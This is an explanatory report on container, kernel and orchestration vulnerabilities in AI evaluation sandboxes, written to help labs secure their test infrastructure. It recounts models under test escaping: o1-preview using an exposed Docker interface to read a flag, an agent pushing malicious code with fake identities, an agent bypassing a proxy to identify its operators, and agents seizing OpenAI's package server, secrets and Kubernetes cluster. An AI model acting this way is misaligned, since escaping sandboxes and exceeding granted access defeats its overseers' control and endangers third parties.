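# Software supply chain risk in the infrastructure AI labs use to test their models

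## What an evaluation system is built from, and why the model changes the threat

AI companies and government institutes test what new models can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computers. Some tests only ask the model questions. Many are now agentic, meaning the model receives a task, runs commands on a computer, reads the output and continues for as many steps as the task needs. The computer must be realistic enough for the task and closed enough that the commands do no harm elsewhere. Testers call this restricted environment a sandbox. They build it mostly from software that other people wrote for other purposes, such as the Linux operating system, the container tool Docker, the cluster manager Kubernetes and servers that supply software packages.

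A system's software supply chain is the outside code, images, services and suppliers it depends on. In an evaluation system, a weakness in that chain may let the model being tested escape its sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had escaped through a flaw in a package server and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### One test from start to finish

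An agentic test starts with the evaluation harness, the software that gives a model its task, passes on its commands and scores the result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a harness called Inspect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has built a cloud platform on Inspect, and Apollo Research, another evaluator, builds all its new tests on Inspect. Sharing a harness means more people look at the code, but any bug they miss is in several organisations' tests at once.

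AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a layout in which the harness stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. The model runs separately, on the servers of whoever hosts it. An escape therefore means that the model's commands take effect on a machine where they should not, but it does not mean that the model has copied itself anywhere.

The harness depends on its own code and on the packages it imports. A failure in either would put the tasks, the expected answers and the connection to the model's host at risk, because the harness's process holds all three. Output from the sandbox also flows back into this process, and in 2025 AISI was already considering the possibility that agents would use injection attacks to reach Inspect's Python code. A user can also leave a security gap even when the software has no bugs. AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page in Inspect's manual, warns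 that setting up a sandbox does not move the test's tools into it. The code of tools, agents and scorers still runs in the harness's process, and only the work that this code explicitly hands over runs in the container. A custom-written tool can therefore still use the internet when the container is cut off from the network.

The harness next calls orchestration software, such as Docker Compose on one machine or Kubernetes across many, to start a sandbox. NVIDIA documents a similar stack, with a cluster for the whole evaluation, a container for each benchmark and an isolated sandbox for each problem. Orchestration software must be able to create containers on every machine it manages and set what each container can access, so someone who gains control of it can reach other tests and often the machines they run on.

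Each container starts from an image, which packages the files the sandbox will hold, including basic system tools, a programming language and the task material. If a task doesn't specify an image, Inspect uses a public Python image identified by a tag, a label that the publisher can move to new contents at any time. For users who want to control when the contents change, AISI recommends a digest, a cryptographic hash that identifies the exact contents. A malicious image can run code before the model issues any commands, with access to the task files and whatever network the sandbox has. In a cyber test, the target itself may be an image, so a bad one can also make the test results unreliable.

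A container runtime, such as runc, then sets up and starts the container. A container is a group of processes inside a set of Linux namespaces, each of which gives the processes a restricted view of one part of the machine, such as its files, network, users or running programs. The processes are usually also limited in what they can request from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and network connections. Programs make these requests through system calls, and a container's system calls still go to the kernel of the host, the machine on which the sandboxes run.

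The runtime often works with high privileges on the host, so a mistake in the setup can leave the container with a path outwards. A kernel flaw is more serious still, since every container on the machine makes its requests to that one kernel. Either failure can allow a container escape, meaning access from inside a container to the host outside it, and through the host to the neighbouring sandboxes. A virtual machine puts the boundary elsewhere. It is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program that takes over that kernel must still break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the simulation. (gVisor, which answers system calls in place of the host kernel, and microVMs, which are small virtual machines, also put more between the sandbox and the host.)

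*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions against treating a standard container alone as a strong boundary, and recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside. Whoever runs the test is responsible for keeping all this up to date. Inspect checks that Docker is recent enough to have the features it needs, but AISI tells users that Inspect does not check for security updates to Docker, runc or the host.

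Once the container is running, the model issues shell commands and eventually needs a software library that the image lacks. Downloading it directly would expose the sandbox to the public internet, so an internal server called a package mirror fetches and stores packages for the sandboxes. Before the July incident, OpenAI's research environment gave each run its own container, with a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages, and controlled the network boundary separately. Packages came from internal mirrors, including JFrog's Artifactory. Some workloads could also read web content through a central cache. A mirror connects to both the sandboxes and the internet. If its security fails, it can become a route for egress, the traffic that leaves a sandbox or cluster, and it can deliver altered packages to every other sandbox that uses it.

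At the end, a grader, or scorer, reads the result. A simple one looks for a string in the model's answer, but the model may have obtained that string without doing the work. *SandboxBench*, a set of containment tests in Inspect Evals, a public collection for Inspect, uses a stricter check for escapes. A separate verifier container, with read-only access to part of the host, looks for a marker file that the model could write only from outside its sandbox. A broken grader usually produces only a false score. But scorer code runs in the harness's process, so a scorer that mishandles a file the model wrote could give the model a way into that process.

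### Two directions of supply chain risk

A supply chain attack usually means that an outsider plants malicious code in a dependency and waits for a lab to install it. Many defences against this, such as pinning an image to its digest, check that a package is the one its maintainer meant to publish.

The other danger is that the model finds a maintainer's honest mistake in a package it can reach from its sandbox. This requires no outside attacker. The lab has installed the genuine package, so every digest matches. Pinning can even prolong the exposure, since a pinned image keeps its old flaws until somebody updates the digest.

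When someone reports a flaw that developers introduced by mistake, it normally receives a CVE (a public identifier for a known software vulnerability), and the maintainers publish a fix. A lab can check which CVEs affect its stack and install the fixes. Installing them doesn't protect against a zero-day, which is a vulnerability that its maintainer didn't know about or hadn't fixed when someone exploited it.

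A model under test may now find new flaws as well as reuse published ones. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra found several vulnerabilities in a hardened operating system and combined them to rise from ordinary user to root, the administrator account with full control of the system. The model also broke out of a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host. Package servers and cluster tools have probably had less scrutiny than either target, so a fully patched evaluation stack may still contain flaws that a model of this strength can find.

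Models can also act as the outside attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a cyber challenge that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving the change. A human maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the agent did not have to escape containment, and the investigation found no resulting harm. If the change had been accepted, the project's users, possibly including an AI lab, would have been exposed to a malicious dependency, as in an ordinary supply-chain attack. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

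### The model as the adversary

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, what they start with and what they are after. For a company's servers, the usual attacker is an outsider who cannot yet run code on them, and much of the defence goes into keeping it that way. In an agentic test, the model can run code from the start. Marchand and colleagues describe this access as "granted by design", and in most of the escape tasks they built, the model also has root inside its container. AISI advises users not to rely on withholding root, because a capable model may obtain it anyway.

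The 18 tasks in that benchmark cover orchestration, the runtime and the kernel. Marchand and colleagues left out flaws in particular applications, which is reasonable because these depend on what each operator has installed. A package mirror is one such application, and OpenAI's models got out of their sandbox through one in July. A lab therefore needs to know what other software handles requests from a sandbox, as well as whether its containers are secure.

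The model can also observe the system from inside from the start. In an experiment published in April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform and took steps to hide whose platform it was. The agent identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of one of the human operators. When AISI added a proxy to conceal its internal addresses, the agent bypassed it.

Escape attempts are also cheap. Many of the runs by Marchand and colleagues cost about $1 each, and each tenfold increase in the computing budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. Testers also launch many runs in parallel to get reliable measurements. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, a hundred attempts cost about $100 and give a 63% chance of at least one escape,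 and five hundred give a 99% chance.

Real attempts are not independent. Copies of one model may all fail in the same way, which would lower the true figure, while agents that can exchange findings raise it. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that agents can build on one another's progress and combine vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions into paths that assessing each weakness separately may not reveal.

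The model in a cyber test may also be less restrained than the one customers use. Developers train released models to refuse some requests and add classifiers, separate filters that detect and block dangerous use. OpenAI ran its cyber evaluations without the production classifiers. AISI also switched off the developers' classifiers for its tests, and describes this as common practice in frontier evaluations. This makes sense because testers want to know what the model could do if the safeguards failed, and a filtered test would partly measure the filter. But it also means that containment depends more on the sandbox. OpenAI's tests also lacked the software and standing instructions from its production coding product. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that these safeguards could cut a model's propensity to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1% of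 the baseline.

A model can do all of this without aiming to escape, because a persistent model may pursue the test's goal through the infrastructure if the intended route is hard or closed. In August 2025, AISI said its main current concern was accidental damage by agents, and it described deliberate attacks on the sandbox as something to prepare for. By July 2026, it had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

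### The o1 case of 2024

OpenAI's *o1 system card*, the safety document for a model released in September 2024, describes a small, early case of this pattern. A version of o1-preview without the released model's additional safety training was attempting a capture-the-flag challenge, a security exercise in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and recover a secret string. A bug in the evaluation infrastructure had kept the target container from starting, so the model could not have solved the task as its designers intended.

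When the model could not connect to its target, it checked for a network fault by scanning the challenge network. It found Docker's control interface, which a misconfiguration had left reachable, on the virtual machine that hosted the test. Through this interface, the model listed the running containers, identified the broken one and briefly investigated why it would not start. It then launched a new copy of the target with a changed start command that wrote the contents of the protected file to the container's log, where the model read the flag.

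The testers had connected Docker wrongly, though Docker itself worked as designed. No outsider had planted anything, and the model didn't need a catalogued software vulnerability (CVE). The open interface also allowed more than the model did with it, since a program that can command Docker can usually start a container with access to the host's files.

OpenAI judged the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from models. It also saw elements of power seeking, because when the goal proved impossible, the model gathered more resources and reached the goal in an unexpected way. The company said its evaluation infrastructure had remained secure and did not rely on container isolation or the virtual machine boundary for security. The model was weak at hacking by later standards. The final o1-preview, which OpenAI describes as roughly equal to it on these challenges,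 solved 7.3% of the professional-level ones and none of the college-level ones, with twelve attempts at each, and the company rated its cybersecurity risk as low. Finding an open control interface took far less skill than most of those challenges.

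## Container runtimes and the shared kernel: published escape vulnerabilities

Besides misconfigurations like the one o1-preview used, container software has had serious flaws, both in the programs that set containers up and in the Linux kernel underneath. Some of these flaws let a program inside an ordinary container take control of the host.

### How runc builds a container

Docker and Kubernetes use a smaller program, runc by default, to create containers. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes runc as also the default for Podman, an alternative to Docker. A flaw in runc can therefore affect most container tools in common use.

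runc receives the files unpacked from an image, and a configuration that lists the command to run, the user to run it as and the mounts, which are the directories and devices to attach to the container's file tree. It asks the kernel for new namespaces, attaches the mounts and switches the root directory so that the host's files drop out of view. One of the mounts is /proc, a directory of virtual files through which the kernel reports on running programs and accepts changes to its own settings. Some of these files control the whole machine, so runc covers them, usually by mounting the empty device /dev/null on top. It also gives up privileges that the container should not have and applies a security label. Finally it replaces itself with the container's own program.

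runc can also enter a container that is already running and start another command there. A harness that keeps a Docker container open and sends in the model's commands one at a time normally relies on this function.

For much of this work, runc has root privileges on the host, while many of the files it handles come from the image. A path that should lead to a device may instead be a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another path. If runc follows the link, it does so with privileges the container lacks. Checking the path first does not always help, because another process may replace the file between the check and the use, which is called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. runc can't avoid touching the container's files, because its job is to prepare them.

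### The escapes of 2019 and 2024

In *CVE-2019-5736* (2019), the runc maintainer Aleksa Sarai reported that a malicious container could overwrite the host's copy of runc and so run code as root on the host. The attack required an operator to run a command as root, no matter which, either in a new container started from the attacker's image or in an existing container that the attacker had been able to write to.

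An ordinary agentic test can meet the second condition without a malicious image, because the model writes files in its container and the harness then enters the container to run the next command. Oracle's *CVE-2019-5736* (2019) lists runc through version 1.0-rc6 and Docker before 18.09.2 as vulnerable. The maintainers scored the flaw 7.2 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale, while Oracle's preliminary score was 8.6. The maintainers planned to publish their own exploit code a week after the patch.

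Correctly configured user namespaces blocked the attack by mapping root inside the container to an ordinary user on the host, who lacked permission to overwrite runc. AppArmor and SELinux, kernel modules that restrict programs by profile or label on top of normal file permissions, were less dependable. The default AppArmor policy did not stop the attack. On Fedora, SELinux stopped it for Podman and one Docker package, but not for another Docker package that ran its containers under a more permissive label.

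The 2024 flaw, CVE-2024-21626, involved a file descriptor, the handle that a process holds on an open file or directory. runc marked its handles on host files to close when the container's own program started, which its developers assumed was soon enough. Sarai explained in *runc* (2024) that one handle was still open when runc set the container's working directory, so that directory could be on the host. NVD's *CVE-2024-21626* (2024) adds that variants of the attack could overwrite programs on the host. The maintainers rated the severity of the worst variant 8.6 and fixed the flaw in version 1.1.12.

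Sarai knew of no general workaround except to run only trusted images and never use runc to enter a running container. With some effort, a lab could limit itself to trusted images. But a harness that sends its commands by entering a running container would stop working under the second restriction, so the only practical fix for a lab using one was to install the update. User namespaces and SELinux limited what an attacker could do after escaping but did not prevent the escape.

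### The three flaws of November 2025

On November 5, 2025, runc's maintainers disclosed three related flaws that could each lead to a full container escape. All three could allow a container to bypass runc's protection of the files in /proc.

CVE-2025-31133 is a flaw in how runc covers dangerous files, which it does by mounting the container's /dev/null over them. According to NVD (2025), the US government's vulnerability database, runc did not sufficiently verify that this was the real null device. If it was a link to something else, runc mounted the link's target instead and made it writable. CVE-2025-52565 is much the same flaw, involving the device that runc mounts as the container's console.

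CVE-2025-52881 exploits the way runc applies AppArmor and SELinux labels, which it does by writing to a file in /proc. In 2019, researchers showed that a container could divert this write to a dummy file, so that the label never took effect. The maintainers responded by checking that the destination was in /proc. The new attack passed this check by diverting the write to a different file in /proc. According to *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025), the maintainers already knew this was possible and had discussed it publicly at conferences. They were still working on a broader fix when they received the vulnerability report.

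The flaws are worse in combination. The default AppArmor profile blocks the first one and the default SELinux policy should block the second, but the third can keep AppArmor or SELinux labels from taking effect.

| Flaw | Severity score | Fixed in runc | Mitigations that help | Mitigations that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-5736 | 7.2 | Releases after 1.0-rc6 | User namespaces that exclude the host's root | Default AppArmor policy; SELinux with one Fedora package |
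| CVE-2024-21626 | 8.6 | 1.1.12 | User namespaces and SELinux reduce the damage | No general workaround prevents the escape |
| CVE-2025-31133 | 7.3 | 1.2.8, 1.3.3, 1.4.0-rc.3 | User namespaces; a non-root user; default AppArmor profile, if used against this flaw alone | SELinux |
| CVE-2025-52565 | 7.3 | 1.2.8, 1.3.3, 1.4.0-rc.3 | User namespaces; a non-root user; default SELinux policy, if used against this flaw alone | Default AppArmor profile |
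| CVE-2025-52881 | 7.3 | 1.2.8, 1.3.3, 1.4.0-rc.3 | Rootless containers, where runc itself lacks root, block most variants | AppArmor and SELinux, against the full attack |

Sarai calculated the 2025 scores for runc alone, and expected an assessment of Docker or Kubernetes as a whole to give much higher scores. According to CNCF, an attacker who escapes a container on Kubernetes may gain control of every other container on the machine and possibly of the whole cluster.

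For an evaluation lab, user namespaces are probably the most useful mitigation in the table. Many tasks require the model to install software or change system settings, which is awkward without root. A user namespace gives the model root inside the container but not on the host. Running the model as a non-root user protects the host only if the container also blocks programs that let a user gain root, and AISI assumes that a capable model may gain it anyway.

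Switching from runc to another runtime would not have helped much in 2025, because the developers of crun and youki were preparing patches for similar flaws. LXC, an older container system, also appeared to have similar bugs, but its developers consider any container without a user namespace fundamentally insecure, so they don't treat escapes from one as security flaws.

### Images written by benchmark authors

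All three 2025 attacks rely on starting a container with a custom mount configuration. The attacker must therefore influence how the container starts, for instance through an untrusted image or a Dockerfile, the file of instructions from which Docker builds an image. A model that only types commands into a container somebody else has configured does not have that influence. In the 2019 and 2024 attacks, by contrast, entering a running container could be enough.

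In many evaluations, however, the lab did not create the images. Coding benchmarks often have a separate image for each task, so a lab that runs several benchmarks may start containers from hundreds of images it has never inspected. A benchmark's developers are unlikely to be malicious, but someone could steal their account or tamper with an image that theirs depend on. CNCF argues that the risk is much lower for organisations with a controlled set of hardened images, and greatest where people can introduce unvetted ones. A lab that downloads benchmark images and runs them unchanged is in the higher-risk group. Pinning digests does not protect the lab if an image already contained malicious code when the lab pinned it.

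Dockerfiles can also specify custom mounts for the build, so a malicious one can attack the build machine before any test begins. A sensible precaution is to build third-party images on machines that hold no valuable credentials, and to set the mounts for each test from the lab's own template instead of the benchmark's files. Tasks that ask the model to write a Dockerfile need particular care, because if a privileged builder on the host processes that file, the model has the influence over mounts that the 2025 attacks require.

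In June 2026, runc's maintainers fixed another image flaw, CVE-2026-41579. runc had treated the image's /dev as an ordinary directory even when it was a link to a directory on the host. The consequences were minor because an attacker could only delete files with one particular name or create a fixed set of fairly harmless links. Sarai (2026), in *CVE-2026-41579*, scored the flaw 3.3. Docker users were safe because Docker adds a read-only layer that hides the malicious link, but users of Podman and containerd, a runtime manager common under Kubernetes, needed runc 1.3.6, 1.4.3 or 1.5.0-rc.3. A lab that had safely tried a benchmark in Docker on one machine could therefore be exposed when it ran the same image on a cluster.

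Sarai credits one person with the first report and three others with later reporting the same underlying issue. A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities can probably find a flaw like this, since four people did.

The same kind of error has affected Docker Sandboxes, which runs code in a virtual machine and shares a workspace directory with it through a file server on the host. Intruder's *CVE-2026-77179* (2026) describes how, on macOS, this server followed links controlled by the code inside the virtual machine, which allowed access to files outside the workspace. The virtual machine didn't prevent this because the file server was deliberately given access across its boundary. The flaw scored 9.4 and affected versions from 0.28.0 until the fix in 0.42.0. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) reported no exploitation.

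### The GPU layer

A container that uses an NVIDIA graphics processor needs driver files and devices from the host. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit supplies them while the container starts, partly through hooks, small programs that the runtime calls during setup. The toolkit is therefore a second privileged program, besides the runtime, that handles the container's files. Most sandboxes don't need the toolkit, since the model being tested runs on other servers. The main exception is tests of whether a model can do AI research, which may involve training a smaller model.

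In September 2024, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2024-0132, a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in its Container Toolkit: the contents of an image could change after the toolkit checked them and before it used them. According to NVIDIA's description, reproduced in *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, a crafted image could gain access to the host's file system under the default configuration. INCIBE lists a severity score of 8.3, while OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) lists 9.0. CSA Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) lists the affected versions as Container Toolkit 1.16.1 and earlier and GPU Operator 24.6.1 and earlier. The GPU Operator installs the toolkit on Kubernetes. Version 1.16.2 of the toolkit fixed the flaw.

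A second flaw, CVE-2025-23359, has almost the same official description as the first, and Tenable's page *CVE-2025-23359* links to reports that the first patch was incomplete.

CVE-2025-23266, from July 2025, was a different mistake in the hooks. Environment variables are named settings that a program inherits when it starts, and some change how it behaves. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) attributes the flaw to the toolkit not restricting these variables before it launched a hook. An attacker who could already run code with low privileges could use this to run code on the host. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) gives a severity score of 9.0, and Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)* treats every version before 1.17.8 as vulnerable.

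The two main flaws show how hard it is to avoid vulnerabilities through configuration. CVE-2024-0132 did not affect users of the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way to describe devices to a runtime, so choosing CDI would have been a reasonable precaution in 2024. But the GCVE vulnerability database indicates that in toolkit versions before 1.17.5, CVE-2025-23266 affected only CDI mode. A lab that had switched to CDI to avoid the first flaw would have been exposed to the second if it stayed on one of those versions.

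NVIDIA disclosed another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, CVE-2026-24260, on July 1, 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives it a score of 8.5 and lists toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 as affected. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists 1.19.1 as the fixed version and offers no workaround that meets Red Hat's standards. A lab can reduce its exposure by installing the toolkit only on machines whose tests need a GPU.

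### One kernel under every container

Even a flawless runtime would leave the kernel exposed. The kernel enforces namespaces, system-call filters and AppArmor labels, so a process that gains control of the kernel can change its own recorded identity and permissions to remove these restrictions. It can then reach every other container on the machine, regardless of their configuration.

Kernel flaws of this kind often have a CVSS score of 7.8, partly because the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. A model in an agentic test can run code from the start, so the word "local" in an advisory is little reassurance to a lab.

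Many of these flaws became public in 2026. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists nine named cases with notices dated from mid-May to early July. Exploit code was public for all nine, and attackers were using two. One of the nine was in KVM, the part of the kernel that runs virtual machines. *Organizations Warned of 3 Exploited Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported in September that the US government had added three kernel flaws to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use.

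The most widely discussed escape vulnerability was CVE-2026-31431, or Copy Fail. The kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory, and a 2017 change to its cryptography code let an ordinary user alter these copies without permission to write to the files. A user who altered the copy of a trusted program could become root. UCLA's security office warned that a compromised container could escape to the host, and that examining the disk might find nothing because the change exists only in memory. The bug went unnoticed for about nine years. University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) credits the discovery to a researcher at the security firm Theori who used AI-assisted analysis.

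CVE-2026-80521 is more troubling for containers. It is a use-after-free, an error in which the kernel keeps using memory it has already released. The flaw is in the kernel's code for Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Standard containers allow these sockets because many ordinary programs need them. A process without root inside a container could use the flaw to become root on the host, according to Whittaker's *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives* (2026). The security firm DepthFirst demonstrated this on Ubuntu 26.04. Whittaker found no confirmed attacks outside research.

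Some other kernel flaws complicate the case for user namespaces. Inside a new user namespace, an ordinary user gains a kind of local root, and with it access to parts of the kernel normally reserved for administrators. CVE-2026-23111 was a single wrong character in the kernel's packet filter. Reaching it requires the packet filter and user namespaces that ordinary users can create, a combination The Hacker News (2026) describes as common. In October, a researcher's report on another networking flaw, ZDI-CAN-33367, became public with a working exploit. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, according to the security company Sysdig, removing ordinary users' ability to create user namespaces should block that exploit, although nobody had confirmed this, and rootless containers depend on that ability.

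User namespaces protect against most of the runc flaws but can make some kernel flaws easier to reach. A lab can avoid part of this conflict by having a privileged service on the host create each container's user namespace and by preventing processes inside the container from creating more. The model then has no real root on the host and less access to the risky kernel code. However, the lab gives up fully rootless containers, which offered the best protection against CVE-2025-52881, and remains exposed to flaws like the one in Unix sockets.

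Some kernel flaws can be exploited without local access. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) describes a flaw in the kernel's networking code that Anthropic says it exploited to run commands as root on servers using Multipath TCP, an extension that lets one connection use several network routes. Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux had no fixes as of the October report.

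### Do escapes need a misconfiguration or a late patch?

Some evidence supports the view that well-run labs have little to fear from published escapes, because most of them work only against a badly configured or outdated system. The 2025 runc attacks need an untrusted mount configuration, and CVE-2026-23111 needs a feature that some operators can turn off. In both cases the fix also came before the published attack details or alongside them. runc's maintainers sent their 2025 advisory to vendors on October 16, almost three weeks before publication, and Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025), dated November 4, announced the repaired packages. A lab that installed updates promptly would have had hardly any exposure after the details became public.

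But several of the other attacks worked against normal settings. CVE-2019-5736 got past the default AppArmor policy, CVE-2024-0132 affected the NVIDIA toolkit's default configuration, and CVE-2026-80521 is reachable from a standard container. It would be a stretch to call all of these misconfigurations, since the operator had followed the software's defaults.

The timing of kernel fixes in 2026 is a bigger problem for the objection. Kernel developers first fix a flaw in the main version of Linux. Distributions such as Ubuntu then prepare packages containing the fix, and most operators wait for those packages.

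| Flaw | Fix in the main kernel | Exploit public | What distributions had released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) | April 1, 2026 | April 29 | No fixed packages by April 30 |
| CVE-2026-80521 | August 6, 2026 | September 22 | Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04 still vulnerable on September 23 |
| ZDI-CAN-33367 | None merged when the exploit appeared | October 20–21 | AlmaLinux had patched kernels in testing, but not in production, by October 23 |

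A lab that relied on Ubuntu's packages and installed each one the day it appeared would still have been vulnerable to CVE-2026-80521 when the exploit came out, 47 days after the main kernel was fixed. With Copy Fail, the gap between the fix and the exploit was 28 days, and by May 1 Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned of a working exploit "already in the wild". Because the main kernel's fixes are public, a capable attacker can use a fix to identify the vulnerability before most machines have received it.

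Stricter container settings would have stopped Copy Fail without a patch. The attack begins by opening a rarely used type of socket. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, recommended in *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026) that operators block this socket type in all containers with seccomp, the kernel's system-call filter, even after patching. It said the block prevented exploitation on unpatched kernels. This supports letting sandboxes use only the system calls and socket types their tasks need. The same approach does not work against CVE-2026-80521, because blocking Unix sockets would break too much ordinary software.

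The objection also overlooks the danger from flaws that aren't yet public. Most operators face little risk from these, because attackers who hold a zero-day tend to save it for valuable targets. A model under test has no such reason to hold back, and the lab is the target it can reach. Copy Fail was exploitable for nine years before it was published, and the masking flaw in runc affected every known version. Updating promptly and using strict settings are still worthwhile because they block the easiest attacks, but they can't make an ordinary container reliably contain a model that can find kernel flaws by itself.

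## Orchestration tools, notebooks and the evaluation harness

The software that starts and supervises sandboxes can create containers, read passwords and reach other machines as part of its normal work. A model that gains these permissions doesn't need a flaw in runc or the kernel, because even a fully patched host will carry out its requests as if they came from the lab's staff.

### What the control layer holds

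A Kubernetes cluster has worker machines, called nodes, and a set of programs, called the control plane, that decide what runs on them. The cluster runs containers in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that share a network address. Every request to start a pod or read a setting goes to the API server, which checks who sent it and whether the sender has permission. A program on each node then uses the container runtime to start that node's pods.

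Software inside the cluster needs an identity, called a service account, to make such requests. By default, Kubernetes puts a service account token in every pod's file system. The token works like a password, so any program that can read it can use the account's rights. The default account can do very little. But a harness that starts a fresh sandbox for each task needs an account that can create pods, and a model that obtained the harness's token could create pods too. Operators can turn off the automatic token, and few sandboxes need one.

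Permission to create pods grants more access than it seems to. Anyone who can create pods in a namespace (a named division of the cluster) can also read any secret there, because a new pod can be given any of those secrets. Unless the operator has added rules about pod settings, they can also create a pod that reads the node's own files. Kubernetes' documentation warns about this, but it is easy to write a role (a set of permissions) that allows too much, and doing so causes no visible failure.

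Secrets are stored passwords, keys and certificates. In an evaluation system, they may include the key for the service that hosts the model, the login for the image registry and credentials for the cloud account used to rent the machines. Larger operators often keep secrets in a separate secrets manager, and the cluster then holds the credentials that open it. The continuous integration platform, which builds and installs software automatically, is another valuable target because its tokens may let anyone who holds them change what runs on many machines.

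The model's own sandbox normally needs none of this. It needs the task files, some tools and perhaps a way to fetch packages.

### Escapes that need no bug

Docker's daemon, the background program that creates containers, usually runs as root and takes commands through a special file called a socket. Developers sometimes attach this socket to a container because a task requires the model to build an image, or because the harness itself runs in a container and needs to start others. By default, Docker does not restrict which commands a program can send through the socket, so any program that can use it can create a container with the host's whole disk attached. Attaching the socket as read-only does not prevent this, because that setting protects the file but does not limit the commands sent through it. The interface that o1-preview found in 2024 gave the same control through a network connection.

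A privileged container is almost as open. It has access to the host's devices, including disks, and all of root's special powers, and it runs without the system-call filter. The setting exists for software that must manage the machine, such as storage drivers. A model with root in such a container can reach the host's disk without exploiting a vulnerability.

Marchand and colleagues rate the difficulty of escaping through privileged containers, writable host directories or an exposed Docker daemon at 1 or 2 out of 5, meaning a security professional should need less than half an hour. They found that large frontier models often succeeded at these escapes, and they note that these misconfigurations occur in "ad-hoc evaluation harnesses" as well as in developer tools. Four of their other tasks cover Kubernetes, including its control plane, secrets and network rules.

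Their own test system had a mistake of this kind during development. Each task ran in a container inside a virtual machine, and models found four unintended ways to reach the flag. Two used default credentials that the virtual machine still accepted for SSH, the remote login service. The team then disabled password logins and replaced the default keys.

Vendors disagree about who should prevent this. In July 2026, the security firm Pillar Security reported that three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex CLI, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI) could reach a user's home directory if they had access to the Docker daemon. Miner (2026) reports in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* that Cursor fixed the exposure, OpenAI classed the report as informational and the Gemini CLI team pointed to its documentation. OpenAI's and Google's responses are defensible, since access to the Docker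 daemon amounts to root access by design and the user chose to grant it. But a lab that takes the same view has to check its own configuration rather than wait for a patch.

### July 19, 2026

In July, models under test took control of Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package server, and used it to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face. On July 19, before OpenAI had linked its models to that break-in, agents took over part of the company's research infrastructure.

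OpenAI describes two evaluation runs that day. In one, agents noticed that the machine they were running on had a Linux kernel with a recently published flaw, CVE-2026-53362. They retrieved an exploit for it, adapted it to the machine and gained root access. In the other run, agents from a different internal model found a signing key, and the material needed to decrypt it, which earlier agents had left in parts of Artifactory's cache that required no login. The new agents used the key to create a valid administrator token for Artifactory. That access extended to OpenAI's Kubernetes service, where they obtained full administrator rights over the cluster.

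OpenAI's timeline does not assign every step to one run or the other.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents did | Boundary that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Made an administrator token for Artifactory from leftover key material | Protection of the signing key, and login checks on the cache |
| 14:43 | Took continuous integration tokens from a compromised worker's files, and used cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets | Limits on what one identity can read |
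| 15:59 | Used a kernel exploit to get from a container on an Artifactory machine to root on the node | The kernel shared by container and host |
| 16:35 | Used a controller's tokens to create a privileged pod; a second pod attached a copy of a worker's disk | Kubernetes permissions and rules on pod settings |
| 16:50–17:00 | Took over a running challenge container's session and the network endpoints that other agents were connecting to | Separation between one test and another |
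| Not given | Created public load balancers, which pass internet traffic to internal machines | A network boundary that credentials inside the cluster could change |

Agents read the 956 secrets 76 minutes before they became root on the node, so the timestamps do not support the assumption that the kernel flaw enabled everything else. A patched kernel would have blocked the step at 15:59 but probably not the theft of the secrets, which depended on credentials in a worker's files and on an identity with far too much access.

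The container that the agents escaped was also part of the package service. The agents could already run code in Artifactory, so stronger isolation around each model's sandbox would not have stopped this escape. The package server ran in a container on a shared kernel, close to credentials for the cluster, and processed requests from models all day. A lab that runs its sandboxes in virtual machines but leaves such services in ordinary containers has protected only one of the two places that receive input from models.

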